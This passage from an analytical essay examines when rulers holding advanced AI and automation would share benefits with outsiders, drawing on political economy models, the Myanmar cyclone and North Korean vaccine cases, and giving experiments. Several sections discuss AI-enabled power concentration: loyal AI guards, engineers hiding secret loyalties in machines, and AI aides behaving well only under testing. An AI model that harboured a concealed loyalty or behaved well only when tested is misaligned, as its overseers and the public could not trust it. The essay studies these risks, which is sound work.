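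| Ruler's security (μ) | Chance of survival if the ruler adopts | Chance of survival if the ruler refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 (middling) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Refuse |
| 0.5 (entrenched) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A weak ruler adopts the technology because the citizens will probably revolt otherwise, and an entrenched ruler adopts it because nobody can take advantage of the disruption. A ruler with middling security refuses it, forgoing 10% more revenue to be sure of staying in power. With these numbers, rulers refuse if μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

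The entrenched ruler adopts new technology only for the tax revenue. A ruler whose machines produce everything would gain nothing from taxing the citizens, and without that gain, the entrenched ruler has no reason either to adopt the technology or to block it. The moderately secure ruler still refuses to adopt it. Automation can therefore remove a ruler's reason to share the technology without removing the reason to block it.

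Acemoglu and Robinson also consider income that comes with power but doesn't grow with the new technology, such as rent from feudal estates. The more of this income rulers have, the more they lose if someone replaces them, and the more likely they are to block change. An automated economy that belongs to whoever is in charge would be an extreme example of a source of such income. A foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block change, because a backward country is easier to invade.

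A new technology might make a ruler easier to replace for several reasons. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make threats harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and knows that only two of the country's ten regions are likely to rebel. The ruler can send 500 to each. If industry then changes who is rich and who is angry, any region might rebel, and the ruler can send only 100 soldiers to each. Finally, a ruler who has survived under the old conditions is probably good at handling them, but may not be as good at handling new ones.

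Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. Historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite say his government held development back because it feared that factories would gather revolutionary workers in cities, railways would let them travel, and schools would produce opponents of the monarchy. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II began building railways and freed the serfs, apparently because he thought a backward Russia was open to attack. Industry grew quickly, but so did the unrest that Nicholas's government had feared, which led to the revolution of 1905.

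In Austria, Emperor Francis I refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The first line opened only after his death in 1835, and his successors kept much the same policies until the revolution of 1848. Both empires fell far behind Britain. On an index that sets Britain's industrial output per person in 1900 at 100, Russia rose only from 6 to 8 between 1800 and 1860 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 11, while Britain rose from 16 to 64.

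The British aristocracy contributed little to industrialisation but didn't resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because its position was secure. The House of Lords protected its interests, and the aristocracy gave up power slowly over more than a century. Prussia's great landowners at first opposed industry in the east of the country, but became more willing to accept it after the 1850s, when an alliance with industrialists secured their political position. Japan's rulers strictly limited foreign trade until an American fleet arrived in 1853. They then industrialised while keeping control, partly by leaving much of the new industry to a few wealthy families close to the government.

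These cases suggest that elites worry more about losing power than about losing money. Industry lowered the value of British land, but landowners kept enough power to protect themselves. A ruler who stays in charge after a change can usually claim some of what it produces, but one who loses power can't rely on promises of compensation.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history speculative and say it needs proper statistical tests. Nobody measured how secure the rulers were. Francis I's power to stop any railway he disliked suggests he was deeply entrenched, and it would be circular to infer that he was insecure because he stopped one. His and other officials' statements about revolution are better evidence. They show that some rulers blocked technology because they feared losing power, but they can't show that a middling level of security was the reason.

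*The Economics of Power Consolidation* gives some indirect support for the idea that security matters. In Papazyan's (2025) model, people build up power to win conflicts over resources. Closely matched rivals have strong reasons to keep building, but the further ahead one of them gets, the less it gains by widening the gap. Someone with a huge lead may therefore care less if others catch up slightly. However, the paper doesn't model a ruler deciding whether to share a technology.

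### Bread, schools and printing presses

Steam railways carried soldiers and grain as well as revolutionaries, and a ruler could not easily have the first two without the third. Many benefits of advanced technology would be easier to separate from such risks. The table lists some of them in rough order of how much power they would give outsiders, from least to most.

| Benefit | How outsiders could turn it into power | A form that gives them less power |
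|---|---|---|
| Food | It leaves them more time and money for politics | Regular deliveries instead of farms |
| Cures | Healthy people can do more, and some recipes could help them make poisons | Doses instead of recipes |
| Income | It can pay for organisers, lawyers or arms | Small payments that the ruler can stop |
| Education | It trains leaders and engineers | Basic schooling only |
| Means of communication | They can find allies and plan together | A network that the ruler monitors |
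| Unrestricted AI | It can plan, persuade and design weapons | A supervised system for one task |
| Weapons | They can use them against the ruler | Purely defensive equipment |

Real autocrats seem to make similar distinctions. In *Development and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) use the term *coordination goods* for public goods that greatly help political opponents organise but have little effect on economic growth. They list political rights, broader human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and access to higher education. Other public goods, such as primary schools, buses and health care, matter more for growth and are less useful to an opposition.

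A study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 found that governments were significantly less likely to survive if they provided coordination goods, which are public goods that help people organise. Providing other public goods either made no difference to their survival or improved it. A free press and civil liberties, which are both coordination goods, reduced an autocratic government's chance of lasting another year by about 15 to 20%. Autocrats suppressed coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Fidel Castro greatly improved health care in Cuba, and Kim Jong Il's government committed to raising literacy in North Korea above 95%, but both tightly controlled anything that might help people organise.

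Governments that combined growth with this kind of suppression were more likely to survive for at least the next five to ten years. Economic growth creates a larger middle class with the time, money and education to take part in politics. But in most countries, autocrats could apparently achieve growth without allowing a free press, except at the highest levels of income.

Some of this may be reverse causation. A government that is already losing control may be unable to silence the press, which would make a free press look more dangerous than it is. The study also covers ordinary autocrats, who need doctors, teachers and workers. Even so, it is some of the best evidence for the empowerment argument, because a shortage of money doesn't explain the pattern. Coordination goods generally cost no more than other public goods, and some cost more to suppress than to allow, since the government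 has to jam broadcasts and produce its own propaganda.

The same evidence counts against withholding food and medicine. The risk of strengthening rivals explains why a ruler might ban newspapers much better than it explains a ban on vaccines. If health care doesn't endanger a ruler, and may even help, then fear of losing power is a poor reason to let people die of curable diseases.

### Sharing benefits without sharing power

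Writers on international AI policy make a similar distinction when they discuss how leading countries might treat other countries. *Benefit-sharing* gives other countries something valuable without much changing the balance of power, whereas *power-sharing* makes them significantly stronger relative to the giver. Sharing medicines designed by an AI is benefit-sharing, while handing over a complete copy of the most capable AI, which the recipient can run without supervision, is power-sharing. The distinction is blurry, because a large enough gift of money also gives the recipient power if the giver can't take it back.

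*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a leading country could share: the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished AI systems, or some of the money those systems earn. The paper warns that wider access could spread dangerous capabilities and that rivalry may make leading countries reluctant to share. Export controls on advanced chips already limit what other countries can build.

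A ruler could use the same options at home. Outsiders might have an AI doctor that answers medical questions but refuses to plan a demonstration. They might reach it through a network that the ruler can watch, slow down or switch off, or use a version several years behind the ruler's own. The AI doctor could still cure them with these limits in place. Ordinary people would probably benefit from advanced technology mostly through better health, comfort and free time, so a ruler could give them a great deal of B while adding very little to p.

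Sharing a benefit that the ruler can withdraw might even make the ruler safer. Dennis and colleagues note that a powerful country could use benefit-sharing to pressure weaker ones, and a ruler could do the same to individuals. If everybody needs a yearly dose of a drug that prevents ageing, the ruler can supply eight billion people and still cut off anyone who joins a plot. An officer would then have as much to lose as if only officers received the drug, so the ruler would not need to withhold it from everyone else to keep the officer loyal.

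People who relied on the ruler for a life-extending drug might live for centuries in good health but never be able to refuse an order. The ruler would have this control only while they had no other source of the drug, and so would have a reason to stop them from learning to make it. Such a ruler might share the products of science with everyone but forbid them to study it. Outsiders would then have most of the material benefits, but only for as long as the ruler wished.

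### The danger of refusing

Withholding is also risky, because people have a strong reason to revolt if they know that the ruler could cure their children but refuses to. The term − (α − 1) in Acemoglu and Robinson's model represents this danger. Suppose the ruler with middling security from the earlier table has no use for taxes and cares only about survival. If the technology would raise citizens' output by 10%, the ruler is certain to survive after refusing it but has a 70% chance after adopting it. If it would raise output by 60%, the chance after refusing falls to 50%, so the ruler does better to adopt. The two choices are equally safe if the increase in output is 40%.

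So a very large benefit may be riskier for a ruler to withhold than a small one. But this calculation assumes that a larger benefit doesn't also give citizens more power to remove the ruler. That assumption is reasonable for a cure but much less so for unrestricted AI. The calculation also assumes that citizens know the benefit exists. A ruler who keeps a discovery secret may avoid their anger for a long time.

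Rulers who expect a revolt can try to satisfy people or stop them from organising. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Rulers funded by oil or foreign aid lose less by suppressing the public goods that help people organise, because their revenue depends less on people's work. A ruler with a fully automated economy would lose even less. Discontented outsiders could expect more censorship, but the ruler might well give them medicine too, since keeping them calm would cost so little.

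A ruler might also share and then guard against the consequences. Powell points out that deterring an enemy indefinitely can be so expensive that a state would rather fight to remove the threat. If machines made it very cheap to guard against the population, a ruler would have less reason to fear its growing stronger. But the same machines would also make it safer to refuse to share, so cheap guarding doesn't clearly favour either choice.

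The empowerment argument also applies to insiders. The people best placed to use new power against a ruler are usually those who already have some, including relatives and trusted officials. In *On Dictatorships* (Debs, 2007), a ruler relies on an aide to carry out public investments. If an investment succeeds, everybody learns that the aide is capable and may revolt to put the aide in charge. A secure ruler encourages the investment anyway, but a moderately secure ruler moves any aide who invests to another post, so aides have little reason to invest.

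Mobutu treated his officials in much this way. Nguza Karl-i-Bond became foreign minister of Zaire in 1972. In 1977 the government arrested him, tortured him and sentenced him to death for treason. It released him the next year, and by 1980 he had served as foreign minister again and become prime minister. Mobutu also moved provincial governors every year or every few years, which gave them a reason to take what they could before they left.

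Debs finds that a foreign government's attempt to help by weakening such a ruler can backfire, because a ruler who becomes a little less secure but stays in power will restrict the economy further. Preventing the ruler from moving officials around could also make things worse, because a ruler with no other way to deal with a rising aide might not let aides invest in anything at all.

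## Distrust on both sides, and whether promises can bind

Mobutu could do almost anything to his ministers, but he couldn't find out what they really thought of him. A ruler may fear a population that wants only medicine and a quiet life if he can't tell it apart from one waiting to revolt. In the sharing condition, bad information can make the ruler's estimate of p much too high or much too low. Outsiders similarly can't tell whether someone who wants power is sincere when he promises to share with them later.

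### What frightened people tell a ruler

The economist Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people's admiration is genuine. He gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was very proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests took to sending him every prize, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened. The more people fear a ruler, the more carefully they speak, so the ruler knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

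The ruler's distrust makes sharing less attractive. Praise is one of the few things a ruler with machines might still want from outsiders, and it is worth less if it may be fake. The ruler also can't tell who is dangerous. If 1% of the population would use better health and more free time to plot, the ruler could safely share with the other 99% only by knowing who the plotters were. Otherwise, the ruler must either share with everybody and accept the risk or share with nobody.

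In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled beneath a balcony in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the problem he faced. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. The public then cheers or stays silent. A popular ruler always hears cheering, while an unpopular one hears it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people pretend to support the ruler.

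Next, the ruler decides whether to call out the security forces. This guarantees survival but has a cost, which is lower in a repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition then decides whether to revolt, and wins only if the ruler is unpopular and the forces have stayed in barracks. If a is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone cheers, the chance after cheering is

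**a / (a + (1 − a)q)**

In the invented example below, a is 0.3, holding power is worth 1, and the opposition revolts if it thinks it has more than a 30% chance of winning.

| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Value of power after paying for the forces | What a cheered ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 81% | 0.1 | Nothing, because the opposition believes the cheers |
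| Moderate | 50% | 46% | 0.4 | Gambles on the cheers and survives 46% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 32% | 0.9 | Calls out the forces, perhaps for no reason |

So the most repressive ruler isn't the most likely to fall, but routinely pays for protection against a threat that may not exist. Refusing to share could be a similar precaution. If the threat doesn't exist, the ruler loses very little by refusing, but outsiders go without medicine.

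### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre aide

An able adviser could help the ruler find out who is dangerous. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why such an adviser is also a risk. Gehlbach describes their paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In outline, the ruler chooses an aide, or vizier, and an enemy then tries to win the aide over. The enemy may or may not be strong enough to succeed. The aide judges the enemy's strength and either stays loyal or changes sides. A more capable aide judges more accurately. If the plot fails, the ruler punishes the traitor.

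An able aide can be more dangerous to a ruler than a mediocre one with the same motives, because he can better tell when betrayal will benefit him. Suppose that half of all enemies are strong, and that an aide gains 100 by joining a strong enemy but loses 200 by joining a weak one. An aide whose judgement is right 60% of the time will never join, because he expects to lose 20 even when the enemy looks strong. An aide who is right 90% of the time expects to gain 70 by joining an enemy who looks strong. He betrays the ruler to nine out of ten strong enemies, so the ruler falls 45% of the time.

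Harsher punishment doesn't fully solve this. An aide with perfect judgement joins only plots that succeed, and a ruler who has fallen can't punish anyone. The ruler could offer a large reward for loyalty, but would have little reason to pay it once the danger had passed. Egorov and Sonin predict that weak rulers will be especially likely to choose mediocre aides. In the example, if only 5% of enemies were strong, even the able aide would stay loyal, because most enemies who looked strong to him would be weak.

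In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two authors calls this a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the argument to repression. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises his loss if he falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. Egorov and Sonin think this helps explain disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a terrible decision.

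### Myanmar after the cyclone

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on the night of 2 May 2008. GFDRR, a disaster-recovery programme at the World Bank, reports an official toll of 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, with about 2.4 million people severely affected. Within a week, 24 countries had pledged $30 million. The ruling junta agreed on 6 May to accept foreign aid, but only if it controlled the distribution, and it was slow to give aid workers visas.

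On 23 May the junta promised to admit aid workers and commercial ships. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Myanmar still refusing some aid* (2008), the junta still refused help from American, French and British military ships, whose helicopters could have reached the most remote survivors. The American ships left in early June after 15 failed attempts to get permission. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Navy Ships to Leave Myanmar Without Delivering Aid* (2008) reports that aid groups had not yet reached 1.1 million people.

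There is good evidence that the generals feared an American invasion. *Burma and the Threat of Invasion* (Selth, 2008) traces this fear to 1988, when the army crushed a democratic uprising. On 7 May 2008, France's foreign minister proposed that the United Nations authorise aid deliveries without the junta's consent, and some commentators called for an invasion. The American commander promised that no troops would stay overnight and invited Burmese officials to inspect the supplies and ride in the helicopters. Selth doubts that any assurance could have worked after twenty years of hostility. He also thinks an invasion was never likely, so the generals' fear, though sincere, was mistaken.

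Fear of foreigners doesn't explain everything the junta did. According to American diplomatic cables described in DVB's *Paranoia, egotism fueled Nargis death toll*, four Burmese divisions were ready to join the rescue, but a top general refused to send them. Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010) reports that the government set aside only about $50,000 for its first emergency fund, despite having an estimated $5 billion or more in foreign reserves. The government also held a constitutional referendum in most of the country on 10 May, a week after the storm.

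According to the cables, Than Shwe, the head of the junta, didn't want the army to look as if it needed help, and no senior official dared to tell him how bad the disaster was. Diplomats heard much of this second-hand, but it fits Wintrobe's account well. Distrust probably explains why the junta turned the warships away. Pride, poor information and indifference better explain the idle soldiers and the tiny fund.

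Nobody knows how many people died because of the delay. Human Rights Watch says the storm killed nearly all of the victims within hours, so the refusal can't account for most of the deaths. A deputy minister said an assessment had found no later deaths from disease or starvation (China Daily, 2008), though the government had an obvious interest in saying so.

Pakistan accepted similar help after the 2005 earthquake. Its ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, had taken power in a coup, but he let American forces join the relief work despite the risk of a public backlash, as AFP (2008) noted while Myanmar was still refusing such help. Musharraf was an American ally and had much less reason than Myanmar's rulers to expect an invasion.

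### North Korea and the vaccines

In 2021, COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, planned to send North Korea 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses by the end of May. The Nation Thailand's *North Korea refuses COVAX monitoring, causing delays in vaccination* (2021) reports that the delivery stalled because the government resisted checks on how it used the doses. In July, an anonymous source in The Korea Times' *North Korea not cooperating with global vaccine distribution program* (2021) said North Korea had completed two of seven required steps and refused entry to aid workers.

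That September, North Korea turned down 2.97 million doses of the Chinese Sinovac vaccine, enough for about 1.5 million people at two doses each. EFE's *North Korea rejects 2.97 million Sinovac Covid-19 vaccine doses* quotes the health ministry's explanation that the doses could go to worse-affected countries.

North Korea admitted its first COVID-19 outbreak only in May 2022 and reported 74 deaths, though the real number is unknown. *Behind Shuttered Borders*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on conversations with 100 North Koreans in late 2023. Ninety-two said that they or someone they knew had caught the virus, in many cases before the government admitted to any infections. The sample wasn't random, and few people had access to tests. Local officials were afraid to report suspected cases, so the leadership may not have known how far the disease had spread.

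Distrust is one of several competing explanations. CSIS's *North Korea's Covid-19 Lockdown* reports that officials privately preferred the more effective mRNA vaccines, and that the lockdown helped the government control markets and keep out foreign information. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* mentions fears about side effects and a wish to save face. Asia Society's *COVID and North Korea* says foreign vaccines would have been awkward for a government that preaches self-reliance, though Kim Jong Un and his circle had reportedly taken a Chinese one.

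The government didn't object to vaccinating its people. Before the pandemic, it routinely immunised more than 95% of them against diseases such as measles. It accepted Chinese COVID-19 vaccines in 2022, and in July 2024 it took more than four million doses of other vaccines, according to UNICEF's *Life-Saving Vaccines for Children and Pregnant Women* (2024). It seems to have objected to foreign monitors and to these particular vaccines. Distrust probably contributed, but we can't say it was decisive.

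The Diplomat (2021) noted that Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela accepted a large COVAX shipment the same month North Korea refused one. The United States had imposed heavy sanctions on Maduro and openly wanted him gone, so having a powerful enemy abroad doesn't always make a ruler refuse help.

Both refusals concerned help from foreigners. A ruler whose own machines made the medicine would have no foreign ships or monitors to worry about, but might still distrust the patients.

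### Promises on the way to power

People seeking power need allies, and can promise them a great deal. The promises come due only if they win, and then they can decide whether to keep them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that the temptation to cheat past supporters is a central problem of politics. This temptation also hurts the leader, because people who expect him to cheat them won't fight for him.

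Suppose a contender recruits ten captains and promises each of them 10 units a year. Once he rules, a challenger appears on average once every ten years. The ruler beats 90% of challengers with all ten captains, 88% with nine, and none without any captains. The throne is worth 2,000 units to him. If he stops paying one captain, he saves 10 a year and adds 0.2 percentage points to his yearly risk of losing the throne, an expected loss of 4 a year. So he cheats the captain, who should have expected this when he was recruited.

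Now suppose the captains meet regularly and will all abandon a ruler who cheats any one of them. Cheating one captain then adds nine percentage points to the yearly risk, an expected loss of 180. Even cheating all ten would save only 100, so the ruler keeps his word. Myerson concludes that an absolute leader can credibly recruit only limited support, and does better by organising supporters into a court that could bring him down.

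This works only while the ruler may need the captains again. If challengers came less often than about once every 18 years, the ruler in this example would gain by cheating all ten captains. A ruler with an army of machines wouldn't need them. The farmer in a distant province never had a place at the court, so its members have no obvious reason to enforce promises made to him.

In *Accessing the State*, Meng reaches a related conclusion about modern dictatorships. Institutions restrain a leader only if they give other powerful people access to the state, which makes those people better able to challenge the leader. A ruler who wants to make a believable promise may therefore have to accept a higher p.

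### Giving away the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson, who studied rulers who blocked railways because they feared change, have also explained why some elites gave up power voluntarily. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), a rich elite rules a poor majority. Occasionally, a crisis such as a war or a recession makes it easier for the poor to revolt. The elite can offer them money, but the poor know the payments may stop when the crisis ends.

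Suppose the elite can pay the poor 10 units a year, and the poor value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If the elite pays only in years when a revolt is possible, and f is the chance of this in any future year, the offer is worth

**10 + 90f**

to the poor. A revolution is worth 50 to them. If they could revolt every other year, the elite's offer would be worth 55, and they would accept it. If they could revolt only once in ten years, it would be worth 19, and they would revolt now. Giving them the vote lets them set taxes themselves and collect 10 every year, which is worth 100.

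The elite has to make a more lasting concession when the poor are rarely dangerous, because people who will soon be weak again have the most reason to demand something the ruler can't easily take back.

The British Reform Act of 1832 fits this fairly well. It followed serious unrest, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) suggest that part of the elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. Both motives may have mattered.

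In either case, the vote lasts only if it is difficult to cancel. A British government that wanted to take the vote back would have needed soldiers willing to face the crowds. A ruler whose machines obeyed every order could ignore a result he disliked, even after centuries of elections. The vote would protect people only if the machines obeyed whoever won.

### Contracts written before the money arrives

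Companies may become enormously rich from AI before anyone rules the world with it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies sign a contract well in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share would depend on the size of the profits relative to the world's total output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits within this band that the company gives away |
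|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Signing early is cheap because a company will probably never have to pay. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching that position, the promise would have cost about $650 million in present value. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

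If a company does win, the same feature gives it a strong reason to avoid paying. Under that schedule, a company whose profits were half of world output would owe about $58 trillion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and deliberate evasion, and admit that the clause probably can't prevent deliberate evasion alone. The clause relies on courts that can make the company pay, and no court could overrule the company's owners if they became rulers in the sense used here.

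No leading AI company appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI had adopted a related idea in 2019, when it limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose enough.

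Suppose an early investment of $1 billion had grown to $1 trillion. Under the old limit, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $900 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps the full $1 trillion. The nonprofit may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful but not extraordinarily so, since it owns a quarter of the company however much investors earn. But the limit would have mattered most if there were an extraordinary windfall, and OpenAI removed it before anyone knew whether there would be one.

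### Promises that machines enforce

An agreement enforced by an AI system that nobody could bribe or reprogram might be harder to escape than a contract. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years. Their paper is about stability in general, but one such goal could be to uphold an agreement to share.

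The parties would first need to record what they had agreed. A written treaty can't anticipate every dispute, so they might store a whole AI mind that understood the agreement and could judge new cases. Digital error correction would keep copies of this mind accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents. The institution could restart an unchanged copy for important decisions, in case the working systems had drifted from their original goals. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences to judge a case and follow the majority.

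The institution would also need to be able to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to do so. If one person could still switch it off, its promise to share would be no more reliable than that person's.

Rivals could build the enforcer together before they know which of them will win, as insurance against losing. Once one of them has won, the winner no longer needs that insurance. A winner who wanted to share might still build an enforcer to guard against a change of heart or a selfish successor. The winner would then no longer be a ruler on any question the enforcer controlled.

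Every party would have to be sure that nobody had secretly built the system to favour someone else, and that it would do what they meant. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about how to control advanced AI than about how to control other people. They thought enough time and effort could probably solve the problem, but didn't claim that anyone would solve it in time. A mistake in a system built to resist change could be very hard to correct.

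### Whose distrust would loyal AI reduce?

Loyal AI would help the ruler most directly in choosing aides. An AI aide that didn't want the enemy's bribe would gain nothing from treason, however good its judgement, so the ruler could have an adviser both able and safe. Developers might test such an aide in thousands of staged plots, and perhaps read its thoughts to check that it wasn't just behaving well for the test.

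But most rulers couldn't do the checking themselves. They would have to trust engineers, or other AI systems that engineers had built. An engineer who could hide a second loyalty in the machines would be in much the same position as the clever vizier. The ruler would have fewer people to fear, but each could be far more dangerous.

AI could also ease Wintrobe's dilemma. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, more repression always means worse information. A ruler whose machines read everyone's messages might have both cheap security forces and good information. A ruler who knew who was plotting could safely give medicine to almost everyone else. But people who know they are being watched will still hide what they can, and a record of what they do today won't always show what they would do if the ruler looked weak.

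Machines that are perfectly loyal to the ruler would reassure him, but not outsiders. Outsiders would need to inspect the machines for themselves and know that the ruler couldn't give new orders afterwards. The ruler can reduce his own distrust while keeping full control, but he can reduce theirs only by giving some up. A self-interested ruler will therefore probably build loyal guards long before building an enforcer that outsiders could trust.

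Outsiders and minor allies have the most bargaining power before those guards exist, when anyone who wants to rule still needs engineers, officers and investors. These helpers could refuse to cooperate until that person accepted an enforcer they had inspected. They would have to include everyone else in the bargain, since an enforcer that protected only the engineers' share would do nothing for the farmer.

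## Goodwill, indifference and malice: what people do when helping is free

Engineers and officers would need some goodwill towards the farmer to insist on a share for him as well as for themselves. A ruler who faced no such demand would also need some goodwill to share with him. This goodwill is w in the sharing condition. When sharing is free and safe and brings the ruler nothing in return, whether the ruler shares depends on the sign of w.

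Economists have spent decades measuring something like w, which they call a *social preference*, in ordinary people, though nobody has measured w in a ruler with limitless machines. Fehr and Charness (2024) define people as having social preferences if their satisfaction depends on at least one other person's material payoff as well as their own.

### A free gift to a stranger

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) had 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students, divide small sums between themselves and anonymous others. In one choice, the chooser got $4 either way and decided whether the other person got $4 or $7.50. Eight of the 26 people who faced this choice (31%) chose $4 for the other person.

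With so few people, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 50%. The eight people's motives are also unclear. Some may have disliked coming second, and others may have had no preference and ticked a box at random. If 62% of people were indifferent and tossed a coin, 31% would refuse even if nobody wished the stranger ill.

Charness and Rabin describe such motives with a simple formula. If B is the chooser and A the other person, then

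**value to B = (1 − w) × B's money + w × A's money**

Here w has the same sign as in the sharing condition, but its value depends on whether B is ahead of A or behind, and it falls if A has behaved badly. A *competitive* person gives others a negative weight in both positions, because they want the largest possible lead. A *difference-averse* person wants equal payoffs, so their weight is negative when they are behind and positive when they are ahead. People with *social-welfare* preferences want everyone to have more, and care most about whoever has least.

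A ruler with vast resources would be far ahead of everyone, so difference-averse rulers would want to share and only competitive ones would want to hold outsiders back. The $4 choice can't separate these two types, because both have a reason to refuse a gift that would put the other person ahead. The share of people who would refuse a free gift to someone much poorer is therefore probably lower than 31%.

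Some of the other choices come closer to the ruler's position. In Berkeley, 73% of 22 people gave up $1 so that someone else could have $4 more, which left them both with $6. In Barcelona, only 33% of 36 people made a sacrifice at the same one-to-four rate when it would leave them with less than the other person. When 36 people could give up $2 to deprive someone else of $8, none of them did.

Charness and Rabin also tested free gifts in games where the other person moved first, either taking a fixed pair of payoffs or letting the chooser decide. Choosers again got the same payoff whichever option they picked. The amounts below are in experimental units, with 100 units worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and $1 in Berkeley.

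| What the other person passed up | What the free gift would do for them | Choosers who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 750 for themselves and nothing for the chooser | Raise 400 to 750, ahead of the chooser's 400 | 6% of 36 |
| 550 each | Raise 400 to 750, ahead of the chooser's 400 | 33% of 36 |
| 100 for themselves and 1,000 for the chooser | Raise 75 to 125, level with the chooser | 34% of 32 |
| 450 for themselves and 900 for the chooser | Raise 200 to 400, level with the chooser | 35% of 26 |

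In the first case, the other person had taken a risk that left the chooser better off, and almost no choosers withheld the gift. In the last two, the other person had cost the chooser a lot of money, and about a third of choosers withheld a gift that would only have made the two equal. The most likely reason is resentment. A ruler who had put down a revolt might feel similarly about the rebels' province. So w may be positive for outsiders in general but negative for those the ruler thinks have behaved badly.

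### How giving responds to its price

Most gifts cost something, and economists can treat that cost as a price. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with a stranger several times. A token could be worth more to the student than to the stranger, or less, so giving the stranger a dollar cost the student between 25 cents and $4.

| Cost of giving the stranger $1 | Average share of tokens given |
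|---|---|
| $4.00 | 9% |
| $3.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 21% |
| $1.00 | 17–24% |
| $0.50 | 30–32% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 | 37% |

People gave only modestly more when giving was cheap. At the lowest price, students gave up an average of about $1.50 of a possible $4, and the stranger got about $5.90. Only one of the five groups saw the highest and lowest prices, so the results at those prices are less certain than the ones in between.

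The averages combine students who behaved very differently. Forty students, about 23%, kept every token at every price. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal. Eleven gave everything away when a token was worth more to the stranger and kept everything when it was worth more to themselves. The rest came close to one of these patterns. Over 98% of students made choices that fitted a consistent set of preferences, which suggests that w isn't just noise.

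As the price of giving approaches zero, the eleven who maximised the total would give outsiders everything they could use. The equalisers would give a smaller share of their tokens as each token did more good, because they would give only enough to make the result equal. They would hand over half at a price of $1 and a fifth at 25 cents. As rulers, they would divide everything equally, which goes well beyond a generous minimum.

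The 40 selfish students are the hardest to interpret. Someone who refuses to give up 33 cents so that a stranger gets a dollar values that dollar at less than 33 cents. The experiment can't show whether they value it at ten cents, a millionth of a cent or nothing. A ruler of the solar system could have a w many millions of times too small for this test to detect and still spare the sunlight for Earth. Selfishness in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a person would refuse to help when they would give up almost nothing by helping.

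Andreoni and Miller also tested whether people would give up money to leave someone else with less. They told 34 students how many tokens they and a stranger would each get, and let them choose what every token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A lower value made both people poorer. When the student stood to get $1 and the stranger $13, seven of the 34 chose less than the full value. When the student stood to get $13 and the stranger $1, only one did. Eight students, or 23%, showed what Andreoni and Miller call jealousy, mostly when they stood to get less than the stranger.

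### Destroying money for fun

Other experimenters have tested for malice and found much more of it. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, students could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. They neither paid nor gained anything by doing so. Partners had the same expected earnings, so there was no inequality to correct.

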